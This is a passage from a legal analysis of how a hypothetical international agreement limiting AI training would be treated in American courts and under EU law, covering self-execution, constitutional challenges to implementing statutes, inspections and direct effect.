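Many lawyers took *Medellín* to mean that treaties are presumptively not self-executing. The *Restatement (Fourth)*, the 2018 edition of the American Law Institute's guide to foreign relations law, adopts no presumption either way. Under its section 310, a court asks whether a provision's text and context are consistent with an understanding by the president and the Senate that judges would apply it directly. The court is more likely to find the provision self-executing if it is precise, mandatory and meant to take effect at once. The previous edition, from 1987, favoured self-execution where the executive branch had not asked Congress for a statute and Congress had not passed one.

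A 2025 appeals ruling shows the test can help a person relying on a treaty. Hurricane Ida had damaged two insured properties in Louisiana, and their new owners sued the insurers, members of the Lloyd's market in London. The policies required arbitration in New York, and the New York Convention of 1958 requires courts to honour such clauses. But Louisiana forbids them in insurance contracts, and under a federal statute an ordinary act of Congress does not override state insurance law. So the insurers could win only if the convention applied by its own force, not just through the statute Congress had passed to implement it.

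Judge Gerard Lynch (2025), writing for a unanimous panel in New York, ruled for the insurers in *Certain Underwriters at Lloyds, London v. 3131 Veterans Blvd LLC*. He drew three signs of self-execution from *Medellín*: an instruction to domestic courts, mandatory wording such as "shall", and a drafting history that points to immediate effect. The convention's article on arbitration clauses plainly had the first two, since it states that a court "shall" refer the parties to arbitration. On the third, the owners showed that President Lyndon Johnson had wanted changes to federal law before the United States joined. Lynch answered that some articles of a treaty can be self-executing while others are not, so the need for some changes did not show whether this article was self-executing.

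The decision abandoned the court's 1995 position and agreed with the federal appeals courts in Boston and San Francisco. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Second Circuit Finds Provision of New York Convention Self-Executing*, Lynch in effect presumed self-execution once he found mandatory words addressed to courts. Drafters of an AI treaty who want American judges to apply a clause can therefore improve their chances by addressing it to courts and using "shall". But few treaties have such clauses, and in recent practice Congress has passed statutes to implement nearly all the treaties the United States has joined.

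### The right to sue

Even if a provision is self-executing, a private person may be unable to rely on it in court. Judges also ask whether the provision gives that person a right and whether the law lets them sue over it. In *Medellín*, the majority noted a background presumption that international agreements create neither private rights nor a right to sue, even when they directly benefit private people.

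A treaty is easier to use in a lawsuit that some other law already allows. The British creditor in *Ware* sued for an ordinary debt and used the treaty only to defeat the excuse for not paying that Virginia law gave the debtor. Medellín used a Texas procedure for challenging convictions, which is why Breyer considered the presumption irrelevant to his case. A defendant needs no right to sue, so an AI company facing a penalty under state law could argue in its defence that a self-executing treaty overrides that law.

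The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 once gave foreigners a possible way around the problem, because it lets them sue in federal court for injuries that violate international law or a US treaty. In *Cisco Systems v. Doe* (2026), practitioners of the Falun Gong spiritual movement accused the American company of helping China build a surveillance system used to persecute them. According to Dodge (2026), in *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute*, the Supreme Court's decision ended a range of human rights litigation in American courts. People abroad harmed by an American AI system could therefore expect little help from the statute, even if a treaty promised them a remedy.

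### Senate declarations

The Senate can usually settle whether a treaty is self-executing before any court considers it. When it approved the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, it declared that Articles 1 through 27 are not self-executing. Those articles contain all the rights in the covenant, including free expression, privacy and fair trial. The Senate made similar declarations for the conventions against torture and racial discrimination. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court relied on the 1992 declaration in holding that the covenant did not create obligations enforceable in federal courts. Since *Medellín*, the Senate has usually stated in its approval resolution whether a treaty is self-executing.

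Lawyers disagree about what such a declaration does. Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a report for Congress, that some courts treat a non-self-executing treaty as having no domestic status at all. Others regard it as supreme law that courts cannot enforce. Some scholars think the only effect is that the treaty gives nobody a right to sue, so a defendant could still rely on it. A 2015 Just Security essay identified five possible readings of the declarations and described two as probably unconstitutional. Ramsey's objection applies here too, since a declaration is the Senate's own view and not a term agreed with the other countries. But no court is likely to disregard a declaration after *Sosa*, so a single sentence in the Senate's resolution could keep judges from applying even a clause that the negotiators wrote for judges to apply.

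### Money and crimes

Some treaty promises take effect in domestic law only if Congress passes a statute, whatever the treaty makers intended. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under an appropriation made by law, and a federal judge wrote in 1925 that treaties promising payment were "ineffective to draw a dollar from the treasury". Tax bills must start in the House of Representatives, which has no vote on Article II treaties. Lower courts have said that a treaty cannot create a crime, because only Congress can do so. The Supreme Court has not ruled directly on any of these limits, but Mulligan reports that many courts and commentators accept them, and the *Restatement* does too.

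The government could therefore not imprison anyone for exceeding an AI treaty's training limit, or pay inspectors, until Congress passed a statute. Whether civil enforcement would also need one is less certain. In 1925 the Supreme Court let the federal government sue to stop Chicago from draining too much water out of Lake Michigan. The Court relied partly on a treaty with Great Britain and held that the suit required no statute. If a training limit were self-executing, the Justice Department could cite that case in asking a judge to halt a training run that exceeded it.

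### The six clauses in an American court

Suppose the Senate approved the example agreement as an Article II treaty and said nothing about self-execution.

**Clause 1, the training limit,** would probably fail the test. "Each state prohibits" describes a duty of governments, and a government usually prohibits a business activity by passing a statute. The precise figure for computing power helps, but the clause doesn't specify what companies may do or what judges should order. It could pass if it read "no person shall train a model above the limit, and courts shall halt any run that exceeds it", because it would then have the two features that persuaded Lynch. Congress would still have to supply the criminal penalties.

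**Clause 2, inspections,** is a closer case. The words "may enter" directly give inspectors permission, and American courts have long applied treaties that grant foreign officials privileges such as consular immunity. But entering a private data centre against its owner's will raises constitutional questions about searches, and a treaty ranks below the Constitution. Under Breyer's criteria, that is a reason to leave the matter to Congress, and the majority would find no instruction to courts in the clause. The president could still admit inspectors to the federal government's own data centres.

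**Clause 3, incident notices,** is a promise between foreign ministries. The executive branch can keep that promise without a statute by passing on what it knows, and courts would have no role. Ratification would not require a company to report anything to the government.

**Clause 4, lower limits by decision,** resembles Article 94, since it has an international body decide something and does not mention domestic courts. A ruling by the technical body would therefore bind the United States internationally without binding any company. Breyer's reasoning gives the same result, because he treated the ICJ judgment as enforceable partly because it interpreted a self-executing provision, and clause 1 probably is not self-executing. Negotiators can choose to make an international body's decisions enforceable in domestic courts. Stevens pointed to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the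 United States has not ratified and which makes decisions of its seabed disputes chamber enforceable like judgments of each country's highest court.

**Clause 5, the remedy,** has the best chance of being self-executing, because it refers to people and states an entitlement. But it is vague, so a judge would have to decide which rights count, whether the developer or the user of the AI system is responsible, and what remedy is effective. The Senate declared a similar promise in the covenant on civil and political rights non-self-executing, and would probably do the same here. Without such a declaration, the clause might work best for someone who already had a claim under state law. If the state then passed a law shielding AI developers from such suits, the injured person could argue, like the creditor in *Ware*, that the treaty overrides that law.

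**Clause 6 (withdrawal)** concerns only governments, and no company or citizen could sue to make the United States withdraw. Withdrawal would still affect them, because a self-executing clause has force in American courts only through the treaty and would normally lose that force when the United States left.

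## Implementing legislation in the United States and its constitutional limits

American courts would probably refuse to apply most of the example agreement directly, so Congress would have to pass a statute to carry it out. Whether Congress has a duty to pass one is an old dispute. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives could not refuse to fund a treaty with Britain. James Madison, then a member of the House, insisted that the House had to decide for itself. Mulligan notes that no court has settled the matter.

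Congress can also be slow to pass implementing legislation. It passed the statute for the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, a year and a half after the convention came into force. *Bond v. United States*, a Congressional Research Service report on a prosecution under that statute, describes the law as tucked into a spending bill of more than 900 pages.

If Congress enacted all six clauses, the statute would make training above the limit a crime, open data centres to international inspectors, require companies to report serious incidents, adopt each lower limit that the technical body sets, and let people sue over AI systems that violate their rights. An AI company or a state government could then ask a federal court to strike down some or all of the statute.

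### The outer limit on what a treaty can authorise

A company can raise the same constitutional rights against a statute implementing an AI agreement as against any other statute. The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Under an executive agreement with Britain, an American military court in England had tried Clarice Covert, a civilian, without a jury for killing her husband, an Air Force sergeant. The Supreme Court held the trial unconstitutional. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, reasoned that no agreement with a foreign country can free Congress from the Constitution's restraints.

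A majority adopted that principle in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). The District of Columbia prohibited signs that criticised a foreign government within 500 feet of its embassy, and defended the ban partly on the ground that international law requires the country to protect the dignity of embassies. The court struck it down as a restriction on speech. A treaty can still help the government in such a case, as evidence that a law serves an important purpose.

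### Powers that the Constitution leaves to the states

Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the Tenth Amendment reserves the rest to the states or the people. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Missouri v. Holland* (1920) is the leading decision on whether a treaty can add to those powers.

In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two federal district courts held that it intruded on the states' control of game. The United States then signed a treaty with Britain, which acted for Canada, to protect the birds, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry out the treaty. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law.

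Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the statute because the Constitution expressly gives the federal government the power to make treaties and lets Congress make laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out federal powers. He reasoned that if a treaty is valid, a statute that implements it is valid too, even if Congress could not have passed the same statute without the treaty. Missouri could point to no express prohibition, and Holmes refused to find one in "some invisible radiation from the general terms of the Tenth Amendment". He also relied on the fact that the birds crossed borders and no state could protect them alone. He accepted that the treaty power has limits but did not define them.

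Many lawyers have thought that *Holland* gives Congress too much power. In the 1950s Senator John Bricker of Ohio led a failed effort to amend the Constitution so that a treaty would take effect inside the country only through legislation that Congress could have passed without the treaty. A federal appeals court said in 2022 that *Holland* "might rest on shaky ground", but the Supreme Court has never overruled it.

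The court had a clear chance to do so in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist, learned that her husband had made another woman pregnant, and repeatedly spread toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles. The woman suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the chemical weapons statute, which covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm unless the person has it for a peaceful purpose. She received a six-year sentence. Bond argued that her crime was a matter for Pennsylvania and that *Holland* should not prevent the court from ruling in her favor.

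All nine justices agreed to overturn the conviction, but the six in the majority did so without deciding how far the treaty power extends (Justia Verdict, *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions*, 2014). Chief Justice John Roberts found the statute ambiguous because its definition was improbably broad. He required "a clear indication that Congress meant to reach purely local crimes" and found none. He also observed that the convention is "agnostic between enforcement at the state versus federal level" (quoted in Blackman, *Bond Dissolves With Federalism*, 2014), so Congress could have left crimes like Bond's to the states without breaking the treaty.

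The other three justices would have decided the constitutional question. Antonin Scalia argued that the treaty power covers only the making of treaties, so a statute that implements one must rest on another power listed in the Constitution. Clarence Thomas would have barred treaties from regulating purely domestic affairs, and Samuel Alito would have limited them to matters of legitimate international concern.

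A limit on AI training would probably survive even if the court adopted all three views, because Congress could rely on its express power to regulate interstate commerce. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) the Supreme Court held that this power covers even marijuana that patients grow at home for their own use. The commerce power was not before the court in *Bond*, so the government had to defend the statute solely as a way to implement a treaty. Congress could also rely on the commerce power if the president had chosen to make an executive agreement, which some scholars argue *Holland* does not cover.

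Federalism matters more for clause 5, the remedy. A statute that let anyone sue over any AI system that violates rights could reach a landlord's software for screening tenants or a quarrel between neighbours, which state law normally governs. After *Bond*, a judge would read it narrowly unless Congress had clearly stated that it meant to cover such cases. Congress also cannot order state legislatures to pass the training limit or state police to enforce it. And it generally cannot use its commerce power to let people sue a state for damages. Someone wronged by a state agency's AI system might therefore get a court order stopping the practice but no money, which may be less than the "effective remedy" the agreement promises.

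### The argument that training is speech

An AI company would get more from the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Its argument has four premises.

1. *Computer code can be speech.* In the 1990s federal export rules required a licence to publish strong encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, and Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, each challenged them. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled for Bernstein in 1999, holding that source code (the form of a program that people write and read) was expression and that the licensing rules were an unlawful restraint on publishing it. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000) the appeals court in Cincinnati also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.
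2. *Model weights are information too.* A company that publishes a model's weights gives others something they can study and build on. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about the sale of pharmacy records, the Supreme Court treated the creation and dissemination of information as speech.
3. *A government that can stop people from making something does not need to forbid its publication.* The Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on large quantities of paper and ink in 1983 because it burdened newspapers. Computing power, the company would say, is the ink of AI.
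4. *The statute burdens speech because of what the models can say.* That would call for strict scrutiny, the test that few laws pass. If the statute also required official approval before training or publication, it would resemble the licensing scheme in Bernstein's case.

The first premise is sound, but it proves less than it seems to. *Bernstein* is not a precedent. The San Francisco court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government then relaxed its rules, so the court never issued another. *Junger* is a precedent, but it held that the government may regulate what code does under a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny. A law passes that test if it serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. In 2001 the appeals court in New York applied the test to a program that unlocked DVDs and upheld an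 order against posting it, even though the court agreed that the program was speech.

A court could reasonably accept or reject the second premise. Weights are billions of numbers that a machine executes, and nobody reads them as an argument. Even the *Bernstein* panel declined to say whether its reasoning covered object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The company could answer that researchers exchange weights to learn how models work, and that the *Junger* court compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read either.

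The analogy between computing power and ink is the weakest part of the argument. The Minnesota tax fell on the press alone, while a limit on computing power applies equally to a model that writes poems and one that predicts protein shapes, regardless of what either expresses. The government would say that it regulates the industrial use of chips and that any effect on speech is incidental.

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is the best precedent for the government's reply to the fourth premise. Congress had ordered American app stores and hosting companies to stop carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the law burdened speech. It applied intermediate scrutiny because Congress's reason, keeping China from collecting data on about 170 million American users, was unrelated to what people said on the app. The court unanimously upheld the law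 and gave weight to Congress's predictions about national security.

The TikTok decision does not settle whether a limit on AI training would be constitutional. The court called its ruling narrow and stressed a foreign adversary's control of the app, while a training limit would also bind American companies with no foreign owner. The law also allowed TikTok to continue under a new owner, whereas a training limit would leave developers no way to train a prohibited model. Still, a court that asked the same questions would probably uphold a limit based on the danger of very capable systems, because developers could still train smaller models and use existing ones.

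The level of the limit would affect the outcome. Scher and colleagues propose a low limit, arguing that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. A company could reply that the public already uses models trained above it, so the limit burdens more speech than necessary. Congress could more easily defend a higher limit, or a low one supported by detailed findings on how algorithms are making small training runs more powerful.

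Other restrictions would be harder to defend. Clause 1 of the example agreement covers only training, but Congress might also forbid publishing the weights of large models that already exist. Such a ban would be closer to the facts of *Junger*, and courts might well split over it. The draft treaty on the *If Anyone Builds It* site goes further and would have each country penalise people who conduct restricted AI research. It would also let international officials interview researchers and monitor their employment and whereabouts. A statute that punished scientists for publishing papers on certain algorithms would restrict speech because of its content, and a court would very likely strike it down.

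### Inspectors in data centres

The best model for clause 2 is the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, whose drafters worked hard to reassure industry. When the treaty's agency in The Hague announces a routine inspection, American officials have about six hours to notify the plant's owner in writing. An FBI agent accompanies the inspectors, and federal law bars staff of the federal environmental and workplace safety agencies from doing so.

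The owner may refuse entry "for any reason or no reason". The government must then get a warrant, and the kind of warrant depends on the kind of inspection:

- For a routine inspection, the U.S. Code requires an administrative warrant. The judge must issue it promptly if the government shows, among other things, that the site is subject to routine inspection and that the agency chose it by the treaty's procedures. For the less dangerous chemicals, the agency must have picked the site at random, and the law caps such inspections at 20 a year nationwide.
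- For a challenge inspection, the government needs a criminal search warrant. It must show probable cause, meaning solid grounds to believe that someone has broken the law.

It is illegal to willfully obstruct an authorised inspection. The inspectors may not see research, pricing or personnel data unless the convention requires it. The owner decides who takes any samples, and nobody may send them to a laboratory abroad. The president can refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, but refusing a challenge inspection could breach the convention.

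Parts of this design would work badly for AI. Research data are usually a side matter in a chemical plant, but a large training run is itself research, so a statute that copied the exclusion could keep inspectors from seeing what they came to check. The rule on samples would presumably become a rule that chip logs and model weights stay in the United States. Foreign inspectors would then have to analyse them there, with equipment that both sides trust.

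The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, generally requires inspectors to get a warrant if a business refuses them entry. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed one to enter an Idaho plumbing and electrical business whose owner had turned them away. They did not need to suspect a crime, because a neutral plan for choosing businesses was enough. The court exempts closely regulated industries from the warrant rule, but in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it counted only four: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. Data centres are not among them, so a statute that let inspectors enter them without a warrant would probably be struck down. One that followed the routine procedure of the 1998 act should be upheld.

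Challenge inspections are the difficult case because a government that suspects a secret training run may rely on intelligence it will not show an American judge, and without that evidence there may be no probable cause. Congress could set a lower standard than the 1998 act does, since *Barlow's* allows an administrative warrant based on specific evidence of a violation. But a judge might insist on the probable cause required in criminal cases if the inspection's real purpose were to collect evidence for a prosecution.

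Property rights raise a separate objection. California once required farms to admit union organisers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), six U.S. Supreme Court justices held that this was a taking of property, for which the Constitution requires compensation, however small the loss. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the rule could threaten ordinary inspections, such as those of food plants and preschools. According to a Lewis & Clark Law School blog post, the majority answered that the government may require access in return for a benefit such as a licence, so health and safety inspections will generally not be takings. In *Safety, Health, and Union Access in Cedar Point Nursery*, Sachs (2022) reads this exception as also covering access that protects the public from a risk.

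Occasional visits to a data centre fit that exception well. Permanent inspectors fit it less well, and Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need ongoing physical access to the chips at first. Congress could strengthen the legal basis for inspections by requiring a licence for large clusters of chips and making access a condition of the licence. The new law would then have to omit a provision found in the chemical weapons law, in the U.S. Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation*, that bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right as a condition of receiving a federal benefit.

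Courts normally award money for a taking and let the government continue, so even a successful property claim would not keep the inspectors out. The 1998 act lets companies sue the United States for takings by international inspectors. The U.S. Code section *Civil liability of United States* requires a company to first present evidence that an inspector took or divulged its proprietary information without authorisation, and the government must then disprove the claim. A similar rule for AI could be expensive for the government, since the weights of a leading model are worth far more than most chemical formulas.

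A company might also claim that the training limit itself takes the value of its chips. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders in artefacts made with bird feathers brought a similar claim, partly against the statute upheld in *Holland*. The law forbade them to sell feathers that they had acquired legally. The Supreme Court found no taking because the traders could still keep the artefacts and charge people to see them. Owners of AI chips could still run existing models and train smaller ones, so their claim looks weaker than the traders' claim.

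### Lower limits set by an international body

Clause 4 lets a technical body lower the training limit by its own decision. The closest precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), a case in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, about the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to end the use of methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries by 2005, except for "critical uses" that they would approve at later meetings. In 2004 they approved 8,942 tonnes for the United States, of which 7,659 could come from new production and imports, and told each country to take its existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full amount of new supply, although the country's stockpile appeared to be at least as large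 as its entire allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued. It argued that the parties' decisions bound the agency because the Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only so far as they were consistent with the protocol.

The court ruled for the EPA. Judge Raymond Randolph wrote that if the decisions were law, Congress had either handed lawmaking power to an international body or allowed changes to a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. He avoided ruling on whether the Constitution permits that by reading the statute and the protocol as creating a political commitment. He gave the example of a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel, followed by a meeting at which the three governments agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, which nobody would think had changed American law.

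Judge Harry Edwards agreed with the result but stressed that it was narrow. The decisions filled gaps in the protocol, and he left open what a court should do if an international tribunal interpreted an ambiguous term. Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) reported that commentators were most interested in the constitutional warning. The phrase "political commitment" is more doubtful, and it would not fit clause 4, which is plainly intended to make each decision binding between the countries.

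A statute that automatically made it a crime to violate each new limit would force courts to answer the question that Randolph avoided. I think the government would probably lose. Congress has several ways to prevent that.

- *It can freeze the treaty at a date.* For methyl bromide, the Clean Air Act refers to the phaseout schedule "as in effect on October 21, 1998". This is safe, but each lower limit would need a new statute.
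- *It can write future changes into the statute.* The same act defines the protocol to include later "adjustments", a formal kind of change that needs no new ratification. Both sides in the case agreed that the decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not rule on whether this technique is constitutional.
- *It can let an American agency decide.* Congress would empower the Commerce Department, for example, to lower the limit where public safety requires it, and make it respond to each decision of the technical body within a fixed time.

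Giving the decision to an American agency is the best solution. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a scheme in which a private company calculated charges on telephone carriers but a federal agency kept the final say. This solution would fail if the agency merely copied the technical body's figures. The agency's decision would also take time, so negotiators should allow several months before a lower limit binds any country. Clause 4 as written has no such delay, so the United States could be in breach until its agency finished.

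The methyl bromide case also shows what someone would need to sue for stricter enforcement. The environmental group had to prove that the rule endangered its own members. It succeeded because experts could estimate the lifetime risk of skin cancer from the extra chemical at between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 129,000, which implied two to four cases among its nearly half a million members. Nobody can calculate the risk from one AI training run that way, so a court might find that an AI safety group has no standing to sue.

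### Which challenges would matter most

The challenges most likely to succeed would do the least damage to the scheme.

| Challenge, strongest first | Chance of success | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The technical body's decisions become criminal law automatically | High | The original limit stays; an American agency must adopt any lower one |
| Inspectors enter without consent or a warrant | High | Inspectors need warrants |
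| The statute bans publishing model weights | Uncertain | The ban falls or becomes narrower; the training limit stays |
| Permanent inspectors take property | Moderate | The government pays, and the inspectors stay |
| The training limit restricts speech | Low | Clause 1 falls, and inspections lose most of their purpose |
| Congress lacks power over AI training | Very low | Clause 1 falls, along with most of the scheme |

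Courts usually strike down only the invalid part of a statute if the rest can work without it. Congress can make that outcome more likely by including a severability clause. Putting the training limit in a separate section from the inspections and the technical body would also help, because a judge could then strike down either of those without affecting the limit.

### When a later statute conflicts with the treaty

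A company that lost in court could still lobby Congress for a new statute. In American courts, a federal statute and a self-executing treaty have equal rank, and the newer one prevails if they conflict. The classic case is *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). New York merchants imported sugar from the Dominican Republic and claimed that a treaty entitled their sugar to the same duty-free treatment as Hawaiian sugar. The Supreme Court doubted that the treaty meant this, but held that its meaning made no difference because Congress had imposed the duty in a later statute.

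A later treaty can also override an earlier statute. In *Cook v. United States* (1933), the Coast Guard had seized the *Mazel Tov*, a British ship carrying liquor, about eleven and a half miles off Massachusetts. A statute allowed searches up to twelve miles out, but a later treaty with Britain allowed them only within an hour's sailing distance of the coast, and the ship was too slow to reach the coast in an hour. The treaty prevailed, even though Congress had since re-enacted the statute, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to override the treaty.

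Courts are similarly cautious with statutes generally. In an 1804 Supreme Court case about an American warship's seizure of a Danish subject's schooner, the *Charming Betsy*, Chief Justice John Marshall wrote that judges should never read an act of Congress to violate international law if any other reading is possible. A federal judge in New York relied on this presumption in 1988, when the government tried to close the Palestine Liberation Organization's mission to the United Nations. A new statute forbade the organisation to keep an office in the country, but the judge held that Congress had not clearly meant to break the agreement under which the United States hosts the UN.

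Since clause 1 is probably not self-executing, a dispute over the training limit would usually involve a conflict between the implementing statute and a later one. Under the *Charming Betsy* presumption, courts would still favour the reading consistent with the treaty. If a later defence bill directed the Pentagon to build the best AI models it could, a judge would probably read it as subject to the limit. If the bill added "notwithstanding any international agreement", the judge would have to let the training go ahead, and the other parties could only complain to the US government.

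## Direct effect: AI agreements in European Union law

Unlike in the United States, a later law cannot override a treaty in the European Union, because agreements the EU has concluded outrank all EU legislation. But the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, lets few people use an agreement to challenge a law.

### How the EU joins a treaty

The EU makes treaties in its own name under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council, where ministers of the 27 member states meet, authorises negotiations, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, normally conducts. The Council then decides whether to sign the agreement and whether to conclude it, which is the EU's equivalent of a domestic vote to ratify. The European Parliament must consent before the agreement is concluded if it covers a field where Parliament makes law jointly with the Council, as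 it does for most regulation of business. The Council usually needs only a qualified majority, meaning at least 15 governments that represent at least 65% of the EU's population, so one government usually cannot block an agreement.

The Framework Convention followed this route. In August 2024, 24 of the 27 delegations voted to sign it (Council of the European Union, *End of written procedure*, 2024). Parliament consented in March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The Council concluded the convention in April, and the EU ratified it on 15 May without needing the approval of any national parliament.

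Under Article 216(2), agreements that the EU concludes bind its institutions and its member states. Once the convention is in force, a Greek ministry will have to respect it under EU law, although Greece is not a party.

International agreements that the EU concludes rank above EU legislation but below the founding treaties and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as Gallo and Labus explain in *The direct effect (or lack thereof) of international law in the EU*. Before the EU concludes an agreement, a member state, the Parliament, the Council or the Commission can ask the Court of Justice for an opinion on whether it is compatible with the treaties. If the Court finds a conflict, the agreement cannot enter into force unless the parties amend it or the member states change the founding treaties. In 2017 the Court rejected a deal to share airline passenger data with Canada because parts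 of it violated privacy rights, and the two sides had to renegotiate.

The Court can also protect those rights afterwards. In 2001 a United Nations sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of al-Qaeda, and the EU froze his assets without showing him the evidence. In *Kadi* (2008) the Court of Justice annulled the EU measure as it applied to him, although UN law obliged the member states to enforce the sanctions. The Court reasoned that no international agreement can displace the EU's constitutional principles, which include fundamental rights. An AI company could make the same argument against an EU law that copied a treaty's training limit, and the Court could review that law even though it implemented a treaty.

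### The test for direct effect

In *R. & V. Haegeman v Belgian State* (1974), the Court of Justice held that an agreement becomes an integral part of the EU's legal order when it comes into force. The EU is therefore monist in principle, but a person can normally rely on a provision in court only if it has direct effect. To have direct effect, the provision must be clear, precise and unconditional, so that a judge can apply it without any further measure, and the nature of the agreement as a whole must not rule out such use.

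In 1982 the Court found both conditions satisfied in *Hauptzollamt Mainz v. C A Kupferberg & Cie. KG*. A German importer of port wine challenged a tax under a free trade agreement with Portugal that banned tax discrimination. Several governments argued that Portuguese courts might not enforce the agreement in return. The Court answered that courts in different countries may treat the same agreement differently without either side failing to perform it. It let the importer rely on the ban, but added that there was no discrimination unless a similar German product had received the lower rate.

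Five years later, in *Demirel* (1987), the Court accepted that an association agreement like the EU's with Turkey could have direct effect. But it held that the clauses promising progress toward free movement of workers did not, because they only set out a programme that later decisions had to implement. Meryem Demirel, who had come to Germany from Turkey on a visitor's visa to join her husband, therefore lost her challenge to an order to leave.

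In other cases, the Court declined to apply an agreement because of its nature. In *Portugal v. Council* (1999), Portugal argued that a Council decision on textile imports from India and Pakistan broke World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The Court refused to review the decision against those rules. WTO members may negotiate over a breach, and the EU's main trading partners did not let their own judges enforce the rules. Strict enforcement by EU judges alone would therefore have weakened the EU's bargaining position.

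*Intertanko* (2008) concerned a law on pollution from ships that tanker owners thought stricter than two treaties allowed. The Court held that the first treaty did not bind the EU, because the EU had not joined it, even though all the member states had. The EU was a party to the second, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but the Court held that this convention gives rights to states, and that ships enjoy its freedoms only through the state whose flag they fly.

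American airlines did somewhat better in the *Air Transport Association of America* case (2011), in which they challenged the EU's decision to make them pay for carbon emissions. The Court found the relevant clause of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change too imprecise for them to rely on. It let them rely on parts of an aviation agreement with the United States, because those parts gave rights directly to airlines, but ruled that the emissions scheme complied with the agreement.

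Gallo and Labus argue that the Court's repeated refusals rest largely on non-legal reasons and leave people without protection when the EU breaks its promises. In 2001 the Court did review a law on biotechnology patents against the UN biodiversity treaty without requiring direct effect, because that treaty, unlike the WTO agreements, was not a bargain for mutual advantage. Jeney describes this shift away from the early cases, but *Intertanko* largely reversed it. A limit on AI training would in any case be closer to the WTO agreements, because each country would accept it on condition that its rivals did too.

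Negotiators can also specify in an agreement whether it has direct effect. The EU's trade agreement with Canada (CETA) expressly bars anyone from invoking it directly in domestic courts, and Gallo and Labus report that such clauses are increasingly common.

### What an agreement can do without direct effect

An agreement without direct effect can still influence a judgment, because EU and national judges must interpret EU legislation consistently with it as far as the wording allows. In 2011 this helped a Slovak environmental group that wanted to challenge decisions on hunting protected brown bears. The Aarhus Convention, an environmental treaty that binds the EU, requires parties to give the public access to courts, subject to criteria in national law. The Court of Justice held that this requirement had no direct effect, but told Slovak judges to interpret their procedural rules, as far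 as possible, in a way that let the group sue.

The Commission can also sue a member state that breaks an EU agreement, whether or not the agreement has direct effect. In 2020 the Court ruled that a Hungarian law restricting foreign universities violated WTO commitments on services. EU law therefore enforces WTO rules more strictly against national governments than against the EU's own legislature, since Portugal had been unable to use those rules against the Council.

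### The Framework Convention in EU courts

Under Article 3 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), the EU will carry out the convention "exclusively" through the AI Act, its 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and other existing EU legislation. The reason, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), is that the convention and the AI Act overlap so much that the convention could affect common EU rules, and only the EU may conclude an agreement in that situation.

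That choice makes it harder for the convention to come into force. Of the Council of Europe's 46 members, 27 are EU states that are not joining, so the three ratifications still needed from members must come from the other 19. The EU also wants 27 votes in the convention's Conference of the Parties. If the other parties refuse, the Council of the EU expects the Commission to propose that the member states join alongside the EU.

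Each party to the convention chooses whether to apply its principles to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database shows that Norway chose the principles without naming any law, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU also chose the principles but declared that it will apply them by implementing the AI Act. It mentioned other EU laws only as legislation that "may also apply".

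Nobody can rely on the convention in an EU court before it comes into force, and even then most of it would fail the test for direct effect. Nearly every article obliges the parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), that wording allows a party to keep its existing laws, non-binding guidance can count as a measure, and the convention is not intended to create new human rights. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but a judge would probably find it persuasive.

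Article 15 has the best chance of direct effect. Each party "shall ensure" that people have effective procedural safeguards when an AI system significantly affects their human rights. But the safeguards are those available under applicable international and domestic law, and the explanatory report lets each party decide what counts as a significant effect. These qualifications are close to those that prevented direct effect in the Slovak bear case. The Council's decision, unlike CETA, does not expressly rule out direct effect, but that does not make the article more precise.

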